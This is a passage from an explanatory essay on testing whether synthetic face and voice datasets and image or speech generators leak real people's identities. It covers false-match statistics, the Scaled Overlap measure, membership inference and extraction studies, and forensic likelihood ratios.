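At an FMR of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false match is 9.5% for 100 photographs, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. The expected number of false matches is N × FMR, or ten for 10,000 photographs. The US standards agency NIST uses this formula for face searches, as explained in its *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. Even for FFHQ, the smallest of the four collections in the table, the formula gives 70 expected false matches for each generated face. The closest look-alike also becomes more similar as a collection grows, according to research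 summarized in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026).

A stricter threshold would make false matches rarer. To keep the chance of any false match near 1% in 10,000 comparisons, an auditor needs an FMR of about one in a million. LFW is far too small to set such a threshold. Its standard test has 3,000 different-person pairs, so only about three of them determine even the 0.1% threshold. Biometrics researchers usually want at least ten expected false matches, or 30 under a stricter rule, before they trust a measured FMR, according to Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) in *Contamination at the Operating Point*. Measuring an FMR of one in a million would therefore take at least ten million independent comparisons. The much larger benchmark IJB-C has 15.6 million different-person comparisons, but the same people appear in many of them. Dai and colleagues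 estimate that, at this FMR, they are equivalent to only about 2.7 million independent comparisons.

### Why the formula doesn't explain everything

The formula predicts a match for nearly every generated face in all four collections, but with the averaged scores, only 23% to 77% matched against FFHQ and 9% to 38% against CelebA. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs, nearly three times as many as FFHQ, so it should have produced at least as many matches.

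Part of the reason is that the comparisons aren't independent, because every search uses the same generated face N times. Suppose one generated face in ten is of a common type, with a 1% chance of matching any photograph, while the other nine never match anything. The average FMR is still 0.1%, but after 10,000 comparisons only 10% of the faces will have matched a photograph, rather than the 99.995% the formula predicts. Real faces differ less starkly, but NIST notes that false match rates depend on the age, sex and country of birth of both people, and gives a version of the formula with a separate FMR for each combination of groups. The formula also doesn't apply to some search algorithms, which adjust their scores so that the size of the collection makes no difference.

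But dependence can't be the whole explanation. With the recognizer IResNet18, only 0.2% of SynMulti-PIE images had a match in CelebA. If the threshold had kept its FMR of 0.1% on CelebA, the images would have averaged about 200 false matches each, whether or not the matches were independent. For 0.2% of the images to account for all of those, each would have to match about half of CelebA. So the threshold must have had a much lower FMR on CelebA than on LFW. Against CASIA-WebFace, the same recognizer and threshold matched 100% of the images, although SynMulti-PIE had used neither collection. A threshold's FMR depends on the photographs used to measure it, and differences in cropping, image quality or the mix of people could all change it.

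The recognizer's own training can also shift the threshold. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) found in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* that many people in LFW also appear in MS1MV2, a popular training collection. A recognizer learns to separate the people in its training data, so pairs of them score too low and the auditor sets the threshold too low. Dai and colleagues measured this effect on another collection. At an FMR of 0.1%, scores for people in the training data differed from scores for other people by only about 0.001, so the effect probably explains little of the phantom leakage. The problem is much worse at stricter thresholds. At an FMR of one in a million, the threshold rose from 0.34 to 0.53 once they removed duplicates and people in the training data.

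### A threshold for the whole search

Dai and colleagues avoid some of these problems by calibrating the search as a whole. They wanted to know which people in several benchmarks were also in WebFace42M, a training collection of about two million people. They took 4,000 people from WebFace42M, excluded each person's entry from the search, and recorded the best score among everybody else, which shows how well someone who isn't in the collection can match. The median best score was 0.40, and only one in 1,000 people scored above 0.52, which they used as the cutoff. With a different recognizer, the median was 0.31.

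An auditor could do the same for generated faces but would still need to look at the matches. In IJB-C, 510 of 3,567 people scored above the cutoff. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, about four of those should have been mistakes. Reviewers examined 100 of the 510 and could judge 58. After weighting, they confirmed 69% as the same person, which would mean roughly 150 mistakes among the 510. Dai and colleagues had searched with up to eight photographs of each IJB-C person, but eight chances instead of one would explain only about 29 mistakes. Many of the weakest matches were with blank or badly blurred training images, like the masked photograph that kept turning up in CASIA-WebFace. A high score helped little, since reviewers confirmed only seven of the nine pairs above 0.8 that they could judge.

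### Scaled Overlap

Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose dropping the threshold. Their measure, Scaled Overlap (SO), compares the best scores of generated faces with the best scores real people get against each other.

It adapts a test from Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, which needs fresh real examples that the generator never saw. Pick one generated example and one fresh example at random, and find how close each is to its nearest training example. If the generator has learned the general pattern without copying, the generated one should be closer about half the time. Developers often train on a whole collection and leave no fresh photographs, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues substitute the training photographs themselves. For each one, they find the closest photograph of a different person. The formula is:

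SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx

- x is a best-match score, using the average of the five recognizers.
- f_S(x) describes how often generated faces get the score x.
- F_R(x) is the share of real photographs whose best match with another person scores at most x.

For a generated face with score x, F_R(x) is the chance that a random real photograph has a lower score. The integral averages this chance over all the generated faces. If generated and real faces have the same distribution of scores, F_R(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average is one half and SO is 50.

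Suppose four real photographs have best scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and three generated faces have 0.35, 0.45 and 0.65. The generated faces score higher than 25%, 50% and 100% of the real ones, and SO is the average of these percentages, 58.3. SO depends only on the order of the scores, so a recognizer that scored every face 0.1 higher would give the same result. The number of comparisons also has little effect on SO, because real and generated faces go through the same search.

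At the identity level, the calculation uses people instead of images. It averages the embeddings of each person's photographs, rescales the average to length 1, and compares these averages. Here are some of the results:

| Synthetic dataset | Real collection | Helped to build it? | SO, images | SO, identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 29.7 | 68.5 |
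| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | No | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| DCFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| SynMulti-PIE | CASIA-WebFace | No | 11.8 | 15.2 |
| HyperFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| HyperFace | CelebA | Yes | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Only CemiFace, SFace2 and IDNet scored above 50, each against a collection used to build it. The best evidence for the measure comes from CASIA-WebFace. All nine datasets scored 100% against it on the threshold test, but at the identity level, the four built with it scored between 43.4 and 68.5, and the five built without it scored between 5.1 and 20.8.

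The results for SFace2 and IDNet are also consistent with how their generators were trained. Both used the real people in CASIA-WebFace as labels, so requesting an invented person is close to requesting a particular real one.

### Copies in CemiFace

CemiFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, but its highest score is against WebFace4M. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute this to conditioning, the extra input that steers a generator toward a particular identity. In CemiFace, that input drew on WebFace4M. Searching only the generator's training photographs would have missed the strongest leak in the study.

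The closest pairs revealed that images 51 to 55 of CemiFace's invented people were copies of real photographs. DCFace's developers had deliberately repeated one generated image five times for each person to make their data more consistent. CemiFace's developers followed them, but repeated a real image instead. Borsukiewicz and colleagues had already noticed the repeated images in their 2025 study and treated them as deliberate label noise.

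Without the copies, CemiFace still scored 89 at the identity level, so they weren't the main cause. The image-level score fell from 53.7 to 49. (The published figures are 0.89 and 0.49, evidently on a scale from 0 to 1.)

### Can a low score rule out leakage?

To test SO, Borsukiewicz and colleagues mixed real photographs into part of HyperFace. The score rose in a straight line with the share p of real photographs:

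SO(p) = (1 − p) · SO_synth + p · SO_leak

SO is an average over images, so the total is the average of SO_synth, the score of the generated images, and SO_leak, the score of the added ones, weighted by each group's share of the images. In the CemiFace test, copies make up 5 of every 55 images, or 9.1%. If they score 100 and the rest score 49, the total is 53.6, compared with the published 53.7.

The same equation shows that the score has a serious weakness, because a dataset can contain many exact copies of real photographs and still score below 50. HyperFace scores 14.7 against WebFace4M at the image level. If 9.1% of its images were also exact copies, it would score only about 22. The score would reach 50 only if more than 41% of the images were copies. CemiFace exceeded 50 with so few copies only because its other images already scored close to 50.

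Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, found the same problem in the test that SO adapts. They built a toy generator that output an exact training example 40% of the time and otherwise produced points that fitted the data poorly. The poor points were so far from the training data that they canceled out the copies, and the test missed the copying. Meehan and colleagues had warned about this and recommended dividing the data into regions and testing each one separately, but SO averages over the whole dataset.

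Mislabeled photographs can also hide leakage. If a collection of real photographs lists one person under two names, their best match with "someone else" is a match with themselves. This raises the real scores and lowers SO, which is one reason Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest a limit slightly below 50.

An SO can also be too high. Averaging several photographs of a person raises similarity scores, as the earlier ten-photograph example showed, so an invented person with many images may seem closer to real people than a real person with few. This might partly explain why IDiff-Face's score rises from 26.8 to 47.6 against WebFace4M, which it supposedly never used. It may also have used some of the same people. Its conditioning relied on a recognizer trained on MS1MV2, and Dai and colleagues found that 88.6% of the people in the related collection MS1MV3 also appear in WebFace42M, the larger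 version of WebFace4M.

Comparing scores across collections is therefore risky. HyperFace used CelebA and scores 0.0 against it, while IDiff-Face scores 47.6 against a collection it officially never used. It is more informative to compare datasets against the same collection, such as CASIA-WebFace, and check whether those that used it score higher than those that didn't.

Speech researchers have used a similar baseline for invented voices. *Speaker Generation* (2021) compares the distance between invented speakers and nearby training speakers with the distance between training speakers. The baseline matters because raw voice scores can look alarming. *Eigenvoice Synthesis based on Model Editing for Speaker Generation* (2025) reports that voices from an existing method had best scores of 0.78 to 0.97 against just ten real speakers, and uses this as a benchmark for diversity.

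### One person in a large dataset

SO describes a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular person has leaked. CemiFace's 93.3 means that if someone picks an invented person and a real person at random, the invented person will be closer to their nearest real neighbor than the real person is to theirs 93.3% of the time, not that 93.3% of the invented people are real. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also checked how often one real person dominated the ten closest photographs to a generated image. This happened in only 4.4% of cases for CemiFace against WebFace4M, compared with 0.7% or less for the other datasets. Many people in WebFace4M have fewer than ten photographs, so the true share may be higher.

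Suppose a synthetic dataset has 500,000 images and one of them shows the nurse whose portrait came from a hospital website. That image can change the image-level SO by at most 0.0002 points, but the leak is no less serious for her.

For individual cases, Borsukiewicz and colleagues recommend rechecking the highest-scoring pairs with several recognizers and by eye. This requires the real photographs, which many developers don't disclose. In *Have I Seen You?* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), an attack on recognizers trained with synthetic faces identified the collection of real faces used to train the generator in 54.5% of cases. An auditor could use such an attack to choose which collection to search, but not to identify the person whose face may have leaked.

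An auditor with access to the generator can try to trace a generated face to its sources. *SynthProv* (Singh, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) did this for StyleGAN2 by combining recognition scores with distances in the generator's internal representation of faces. It ranked the training photographs by how much each seemed to contribute to a generated face, and called the top ones "leaking reals". But some photograph will rank first even when the face resembles nobody in the training data. Before naming the person in that photograph as the source, an auditor would need to know how high the top-ranked photograph usually scores when nothing has leaked.

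## What do memorization tests show about a person?

Auditors use memorization tests to look for evidence that a model has stored a particular photograph or recording, or a person's face or voice. A high similarity score alone can leave them unable to tell whether a match is a coincidence. Some memorization tests concern a single training image and others a person, and a result from one kind may provide little evidence about the other.

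### Near-copies of training images

The best-known search for copies dates from 2023. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. They counted a generated image x̂ as a copy of a training image x if the two were close enough pixel by pixel:

ℓ₂(x, x̂) = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / d ) ≤ δ

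- xᵢ and x̂ᵢ are the color values at the same position in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- d is the number of values in each image.
- δ is the threshold, which was 0.15 in the main search.

If every value differs by 0.1 between two pictures, the distance between them is 0.1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. Given the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion produced a picture only 0.031 away from a training photograph of her. The definition also requires that the search method not receive x as an input, since otherwise it could return x.

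The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in total. Different random noise normally leads to different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, and compared those pictures with the training images. They found 94 copies that met the definition, and 109 after adding near-copies they identified by eye. A recognizable person was the main subject of 58% of the extracted images.

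That is about one copy for every 3,200 captions, even though the search concentrated on the most likely candidates. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Imagen, a Google model that was not public at the time, copied 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images. It also reproduced three of 500 unusual images that appeared only once, whereas Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. A single appearance can therefore be enough for a model to reproduce an image, but a search like this would probably miss the nurse whose portrait came from a hospital website, and it would also need the portrait's caption. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods relied on help such as captions or access to the training set.

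The definition is also much narrower than identity leakage. The prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" produced a recognizable image of Obama, but every training image was more than 0.3 away from it, so Nasr and colleagues did not count it as memorized. A model could produce recognizable images of thousands of people and still produce no copies by this measure.

A small distance can be misleading too. In a second experiment with 32-by-32-pixel pictures, nearly all the pairs less than 0.05 apart showed plain blue skies or green landscapes. The researchers therefore compared each generated picture's distance to its closest training image with its average distance to the 50 closest, and counted it as a copy only if the first distance was unusually small by comparison. Face similarity scores need a baseline for the same reason.

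### Testing whether one record was in the data

Membership inference doesn't require the model to output a copy. The simplest method uses the loss, which for a diffusion model measures how badly it predicts the noise that someone has added to a picture. Training reduces the loss on training pictures, so a low loss suggests that a picture was among them. But a plain blue sky has a low loss in almost any model. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrects for how difficult each record is:

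1. Train many models of the same kind on random subsets of similar data, so that half of the models see the record and half don't. These are called shadow models.
2. Measure each shadow model's loss on the record.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw the record, and another to the losses of those that didn't.
4. Measure the loss of the model under investigation, and compare the heights of the two curves at that value:

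Λ = p(loss | record in the data) / p(loss | record not in the data)

Suppose the losses average 0.20 with the record and 0.50 without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the model under investigation has a loss of 0.25, the ratio is about 20, which favors membership. For an easier picture, the averages might be 0.20 and 0.22. The same loss of 0.25 then gives a ratio of 0.92, which is almost no evidence either way. Forensic scientists use ratios of the same form, though for different questions. (The original version, for models that classify pictures, replaces the loss with the model's confidence in the right answer, rescaled to fit a bell curve better.)

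Researchers used to judge membership inference attacks by average accuracy, the share of correct answers when half the records tested were in the training data. Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show why this is a poor measure. One is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first can reliably reveal whether any particular person's record was in the training data.

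A membership test's average accuracy doesn't show how reliable its strongest results are. On one image classifier, the simple loss method had an accuracy of about 60%, but among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where its results should have been most reliable, only 48% were members of the training set. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly flagged as members, and counting how many members the method detects. In a comparison at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 8.4% of members and the loss method detected practically none, although their average accuracies were close (63.8% and 59.4%).

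LiRA works better on diffusion models. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 of them, each on a random half of a standard collection of small pictures. The attack worked best with a moderate amount of added noise, because all models predict well when there is very little noise and poorly when there is a lot. With a suitable amount, LiRA detected 71% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 7%, which rose to 44% when they averaged the loss over several random noise samples and mirrored copies of each picture. Models that made better pictures were easier to attack.

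The pictures that were hardest to classify with LiRA were all duplicates. If one copy is left out of training, the model still learns from the other, so it makes little sense to ask whether that particular copy was included. But duplicated pictures are also the easiest to extract, so a model may still be able to reproduce a picture almost exactly when the membership result for one file is weak.

### How far a membership result can be trusted

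Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations if few of the candidates are members. If π is the share of candidates who are members, then:

share of flagged records that are members = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

If a test detects 44% of members (its true-positive rate, or TPR) and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members (its false-positive rate, or FPR), then 82% of the records it flags are members when one candidate in 100 is a member. When only one in 10,000 is, the share falls to 4%.

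Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found further weaknesses in tests on classifiers. On one collection, standard techniques against overfitting cut the detection rate from 10.3% to 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures cut it to 0.5%. Jebreel and colleagues also set the threshold from the shadow models alone, because a real outsider doesn't know which records the developer used. With the overfitting techniques and 1% of the candidates in the training data, only 67% of flagged records were actually in that data on average, and this varied widely between models. Retraining the models also changed which records LiRA flagged. The figures may not carry over to image generators, but an auditor of a generator would have the same difficulty setting a threshold.

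A membership test can also wrongly flag a record that only resembles a training record. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that several methods often make this error. For example, a test might flag a photograph of a stranger who looks like the nurse, taken in front of the same hospital backdrop. Rezaei and Liu imagine an auditor presenting a membership result to a judge, and the developer discrediting it by showing how often the method fails on similar records.

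*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection. Someone who wants to prove that a developer used their data has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the developer hadn't. This requires models that are like the one in dispute but were trained without the data. LiRA trains such models, which is feasible when they are small, but nobody can retrain a large commercial generator hundreds of times for one complaint. Outsiders also don't know exactly what else was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: extracting the data from the model, watermarking it before training, and planting specially made records called canaries. The nurse could use only extraction, because she didn't know in advance that anyone would scrape her portrait.

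The objection seems right for proof in court, though a membership score could still help an auditor decide where to look. The score will often be a weak guide for portraits scraped from the web. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) reports that the usual signals weaken for pre-training data, the large general collection that a model learns from first. A negative result is even less informative, since it doesn't prove that a record was left out of training, according to *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026).

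### Testing whether a person was in the data

A developer who removes one photograph of a person from the training data may leave 20 others in it. Researchers therefore distinguish tests of whether a model was trained on a particular image from tests of whether it was trained on any image of that person. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) applies this distinction to face recognizers.

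*This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether GANs, an older kind of image generator, reproduce individual people. The researchers trained a face classifier on 8,631 people, using photographs that the generator had not been trained on. They then generated about twice as many faces as there were people and had the classifier assign each face to the person it most resembled. If the faces were spread evenly, each person would get about two, so the researchers flagged anyone who got at least ten times that many.

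These are the results for StyleGAN when everyone in its training data had a similar number of photographs, usually more than 300:

| People in the training data | Flagged people who were in the data | Same figure for random guesses | People in the data who were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 40.5% | 0.7% | 51.7% |
| 220 | 75.5% | 2.5% | 16.8% |
| 440 | 42.9% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 880 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 0.3% |

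With 220 people, the percentages correspond to 49 people flagged, 37 of whom were in the data. With 880, they correspond to 21 flagged, three of them correctly, which is little better than guessing. But large collections didn't protect people who appeared unusually often. When 80 people had 300 photographs each and another 2,000 had 20 each, 56% of those flagged belonged to the group of 80, compared with 0.9% for random guesses.

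This test comes closer than LiRA to measuring identity leakage because it depends on what the generator outputs. It flags a person only if their face turns up more often than chance would explain. But the classifier must assign every face to somebody on the list, so a person with a common type of face could be assigned many faces without being in the data. This may have happened to the 12 people wrongly flagged in the test with 220 people. The test also can't find anyone who isn't on the auditor's list.

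In *Hearing the Whispers* (2026), Cai, Zhang and colleagues tested three text-to-speech models in September 2026. They fine-tuned each model, training it further on a smaller collection of recordings, and then tried to detect whose recordings they had used. The models clone a voice from a reference clip, so an auditor can supply a clip of the person with its transcript and have the model generate the same words. The researchers made five attempts with each of three clips per speaker, then measured the cosine similarity between speaker embeddings of the original and generated speech. The clips didn't have to come from the training data.

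The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across all three models and both collections of British and other English speech, the lowest speaker-level AUC was 0.84, for XTTS-v2. CosyVoice2 reached 0.98 on the same collection, and the test detected 85% of its members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detection rate for speakers rose from about 47% with one clip to about 95% with seven to nine.

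These figures were obtained under quite favorable conditions. Each test involved at most 50 speakers, so a false-positive rate of 1% must be based on repeated samples of the same few dozen voices. An outside auditor would also have to choose a threshold without knowing who was in the data, which caused problems for LiRA.

The scores also show that a good clone is weak evidence of membership in the training data. The models cloned non-members from reference clips almost as well as they cloned members. In one test, members' average similarity was only 0.041 higher for men and 0.034 higher for women.

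In a dispute like Tsuda's, an auditor with access to the voice tool could try this test with the actor's public recordings. But the non-members in the experiment were ordinary speakers from the same collections, not people selected to sound like members, so training on a friend with a similar voice might also raise Tsuda's score. A negative result would not rule out that the original model had learned from his recordings before fine-tuning.

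Cai and colleagues ran a separate test for individual recordings. Its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it still worked when the non-members were other recordings of the same speakers. Memory of a speaker and memory of a recording seem to sit in different parts of the model. In CosyVoice2, fine-tuning only the part that turns speech codes into sound left almost all the evidence about the speaker but much less about the particular recording.

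### What a name alone can reveal

The tests for a person described so far require photographs or recordings. The *NAMESAKES* test, which Alper and colleagues published in June 2026, requires only a name. They used photographs of its 1,269 public figures to check the answers.

For each real name, the researchers made an altered one as a control. They replaced each part of the name with the most similarly spelled one that began with the same letter, using a pool of names from about 190,000 Wikipedia biographies. For example, "Katie Holmes" became "Kathie Holes". None of the altered names belonged to anyone in the pool. The researchers generated four images for every real and altered name and computed two measures from the face embeddings.

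Dispersion measures how much the faces generated from one name differ from each other:

δ = (1/k) · Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

- k is the number of images, here four.
- eᵢ is the embedding of image i, scaled to length 1.
- ē is the average of the k embeddings.

If all pairs among the four faces have a cosine similarity of c, the dispersion is δ = 0.75 × (1 − c). A similarity of 0.8 gives a dispersion of 0.15, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.6. Altered names had an average dispersion of 0.58 with the generator SDXL-Base. A low dispersion suggests that the model associates the name with a particular face. The search for copies in Stable Diffusion used the same idea, but it compared pixels, so it couldn't detect the same face in a new pose.

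Centroid similarity compares one name with the others:

s_cen = max over other names of (ê · ê′)

Here ê is the average embedding for the name, rescaled to length 1, and ê′ is the same for another name. Unfamiliar names tend to produce generic faces that resemble those of other unfamiliar names, so a high value suggests that the model has made the face up.

In the next table, R² is the share of the variation in likeness to the real photograph that the two measures together predict. The AUC columns show how well the two together separate real names from altered ones.

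| Generator | R² | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Dispersion alone gave an R² of 0.55 for SDXL-Base but only 0.14 for Flux1-Schnell. Alper and colleagues suggest that some generators vary their pictures less, so even invented people look consistent. The Flux models also seem able to depict fewer celebrities.

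For the least famous tenth of the names, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, about the same as guessing. Alper and colleagues see this as correct behavior, because a model that has never learned a face should treat the real name like an invented one. That explanation is plausible for most of these people, but the test would give the same result for someone whose face the model had learned without connecting it firmly to the name. The nurse's face, for example, might appear in response to "a friendly nurse" but never in response to her name. Everyone in *NAMESAKES* also has a Wikipedia biography, so the results reveal little about private individuals, who would be harmed most if the test missed a leak.

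In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) described Marilyn Monroe to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without naming her, using phrases such as "platinum blonde" and "beauty mark on cheek". Nine of the first 111 images came close to her likeness. Fraser then fine-tuned the model on its own best results, and the share rose to about 70% in the third round before falling to 53% in the fourth. This is weak evidence of memorization, because Fraser selected the images by hand and a blonde woman in 1950s makeup will look somewhat like Monroe anyway. But it suggests that blocking a name may not remove the likeness.

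Alper and colleagues also compared the photograph-based likeness scores with human ratings of 100 celebrities. The correlation was 0.56 overall but ranged from 0.36 for Asian faces to 0.74 for white faces. They advise against treating the test as conclusive for any single name.

### Membership without reproduction, and reproduction without membership

A person can be in the training data without appearing in the output, and a model can reproduce someone who was never in the training data. All four combinations occur in these experiments:

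| | Reproduced | Not noticeably reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| **In the training data** | Ann Graham Lotz, whose photograph Stable Diffusion copied almost exactly | Most of the 880 people in the largest StyleGAN test by Webster and colleagues |
| **Not in the training data** | A speaker outside the fine-tuning data whose voice a model clones from a reference clip, as in the tests by Cai and colleagues | "Jolie Fuster", an altered name for which the generator invents a woman |

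The StyleGAN example is the least certain of the four. Webster and colleagues generated about 17,000 faces and couldn't detect most of the 880 people among them, but they might have found more with a larger sample or a better face classifier.

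## How does a likelihood ratio turn a similarity score into evidence?

A threshold reduces a similarity score to a match or a non-match, so a score just above it counts as much as one far above it. In most of Europe, and in Australia and New Zealand, forensic scientists report the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio (LR) instead, according to Vergeer (2026), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*. In the United States the practice is less established. The LR compares how probable the evidence would be under two competing explanations, called propositions:

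LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

- E is the evidence, such as a similarity score of 0.35.
- H₁ and H₂ are the propositions. H₁ might be that two photographs show the same person, and H₂ that they show two different people.
- P(E | H₁) is the probability of getting this evidence if H₁ is true.

An LR above 1 supports H₁, an LR below 1 supports H₂, and an LR of exactly 1 makes no difference.

### What the expert supplies and what the court supplies

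The LR is useful because of its place in Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a proposition after the evidence is in:

P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) · P(H₁) / P(E)

The same rule holds for H₂. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), which leaves:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of one in five.

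This suggests that the expert should supply the LR, and the judge or jury should supply the prior odds from everything else in the case. In Tsuda's dispute, the TikTok account's name, "Nanami", would affect the prior odds, so a voice expert should leave it out of the LR. *Bayesian Strategies for Likelihood Ratio Computation in Forensic Voice Comparison* (Ramos, Maroñas and Lozano-Diez, 2017) leaves prior probabilities out of its statistical model for the same reason.

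*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) objects to this arrangement. An LR depends on the expert's choice of data and model, and nobody can observe the underlying probabilities directly. A juror who would have made different choices therefore has no obvious reason to put the expert's number into Bayes' rule. The paper recommends that experts show how much the LR changes under other reasonable assumptions, which seems fair because the change can be enormous.

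A more common mistake is to read the LR as the probability that the person is the source. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses how probable the evidence is if the person is the source with how probable it is, given the evidence, that the person is the source. An LR of 40 means that the evidence is 40 times as probable if the two photographs show the same person than if they show different people. The odds that they show the same person are 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%, only if the prior odds were even.

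### Why a rare resemblance counts for more

In the simplest example, a suspect's DNA profile matches a trace from a crime scene, and a share γ of the population has that profile. If the suspect left the trace, a match is certain, ignoring laboratory errors. If somebody else did, the probability of a match is γ. The LR is therefore 1/γ. It is 1,000 for a profile that one person in 1,000 has, but only 2 for a profile that half the population has, although the match is equally perfect in both cases.

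Yang and colleagues describe a classified 1944 report in which two Bell Laboratories researchers, C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp, proposed identifying speakers in intercepted enemy radio messages. They suggested recording how common each speech characteristic was, so that a similarity shared by many speakers would count for less than a rare one. TikTok's claim that the narrator had a "generic male voice" is partly the same argument, because even a close resemblance to Tsuda is weak evidence if thousands of men sound like that.

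The strength of the evidence depends on both similarity and typicality, which is how common the features are in the relevant population. That population is the group from which a coincidental resemblance could have come.

### A worked example

Suppose a recognizer gives two photographs a score of 0.35. In tests, same-person pairs had a mean score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and different-person pairs had a mean of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.08. (All these numbers are invented.) If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the LR is the height of the first curve at 0.35 divided by the height of the second. The height of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ at the score s is:

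f(s) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) · e^(−(s − μ)² / (2σ²))

A score of 0.35 is 2.5 standard deviations below the same-person mean, where the height of the curve is 0.175. It is 3.75 standard deviations above the different-person mean, where the height is 0.0044. The LR is 0.175 / 0.0044, or about 40. The score is rather low for two photographs of one person, but it is far less likely for photographs of two strangers.

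Now suppose the alternative is a look-alike instead of a random stranger. Pairs of look-alikes have a mean score of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the height at 0.35 is 2.42 and the LR is about 0.07. The same score is now evidence that the two photographs show different people, because look-alike pairs would produce it about 14 times as often as same-person pairs.

| Score | LR, same person or stranger | LR, same person or look-alike |
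|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 0.35 | 40 | 0.07 |
| 0.45 | 70,000 | 2.4 |
| 0.60 | 15 billion | 460 |

Even an LR of 40 may leave the proposition very improbable. If 10,000 other people could equally well be in the photograph, the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, and the posterior odds are 40 to 10,000, or 1 to 250. The probability has risen about 40-fold, to 0.4%. An LR of 10,000 would be needed to make the odds even.

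Real populations contain both strangers and look-alikes. If 20 of the 10,000 people are look-alikes, the height of the different-person curve at 0.35 is a weighted average, 0.998 × 0.0044 + 0.002 × 2.42 = 0.0092, and the LR falls from 40 to 19. For a generated face, it is harder to say who or what belongs in this population, since the face may not belong to a real person.

### Turning real scores into ratios

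An examiner collects pairs of known origin, scores them with the recognizer used in the case, and fits a model that turns any new score into a likelihood ratio. Engineers call this step calibration.

One way is to fit a bell curve to each set of scores, as in the example. Ramos and colleagues do this for voices. Speech varies a lot with the phone line and the speaker's mood, so they compare the suspect's recording with other recordings of the suspect and with recordings of other people, all made in conditions close to those of the case. This gives them many different-speaker scores but often very few same-speaker ones, because the police may have little speech from the suspect. A bell curve fitted to a handful of scores can produce huge LRs for extreme scores, so the researchers average over the many bell curves that could plausibly have produced those few scores. The resulting curve has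 thicker tails, which makes the extreme LRs smaller. On telephone speech, it clearly outperformed an ordinary bell curve when scores were scarce.

Two bell curves can also give misleading LRs when their widths differ. If the different-person curve is much wider, it lies above the same-person curve at very high scores, so a closer resemblance there gives a lower LR.

Logistic regression avoids this by assuming a straight line:

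log(LR) = α + β · s

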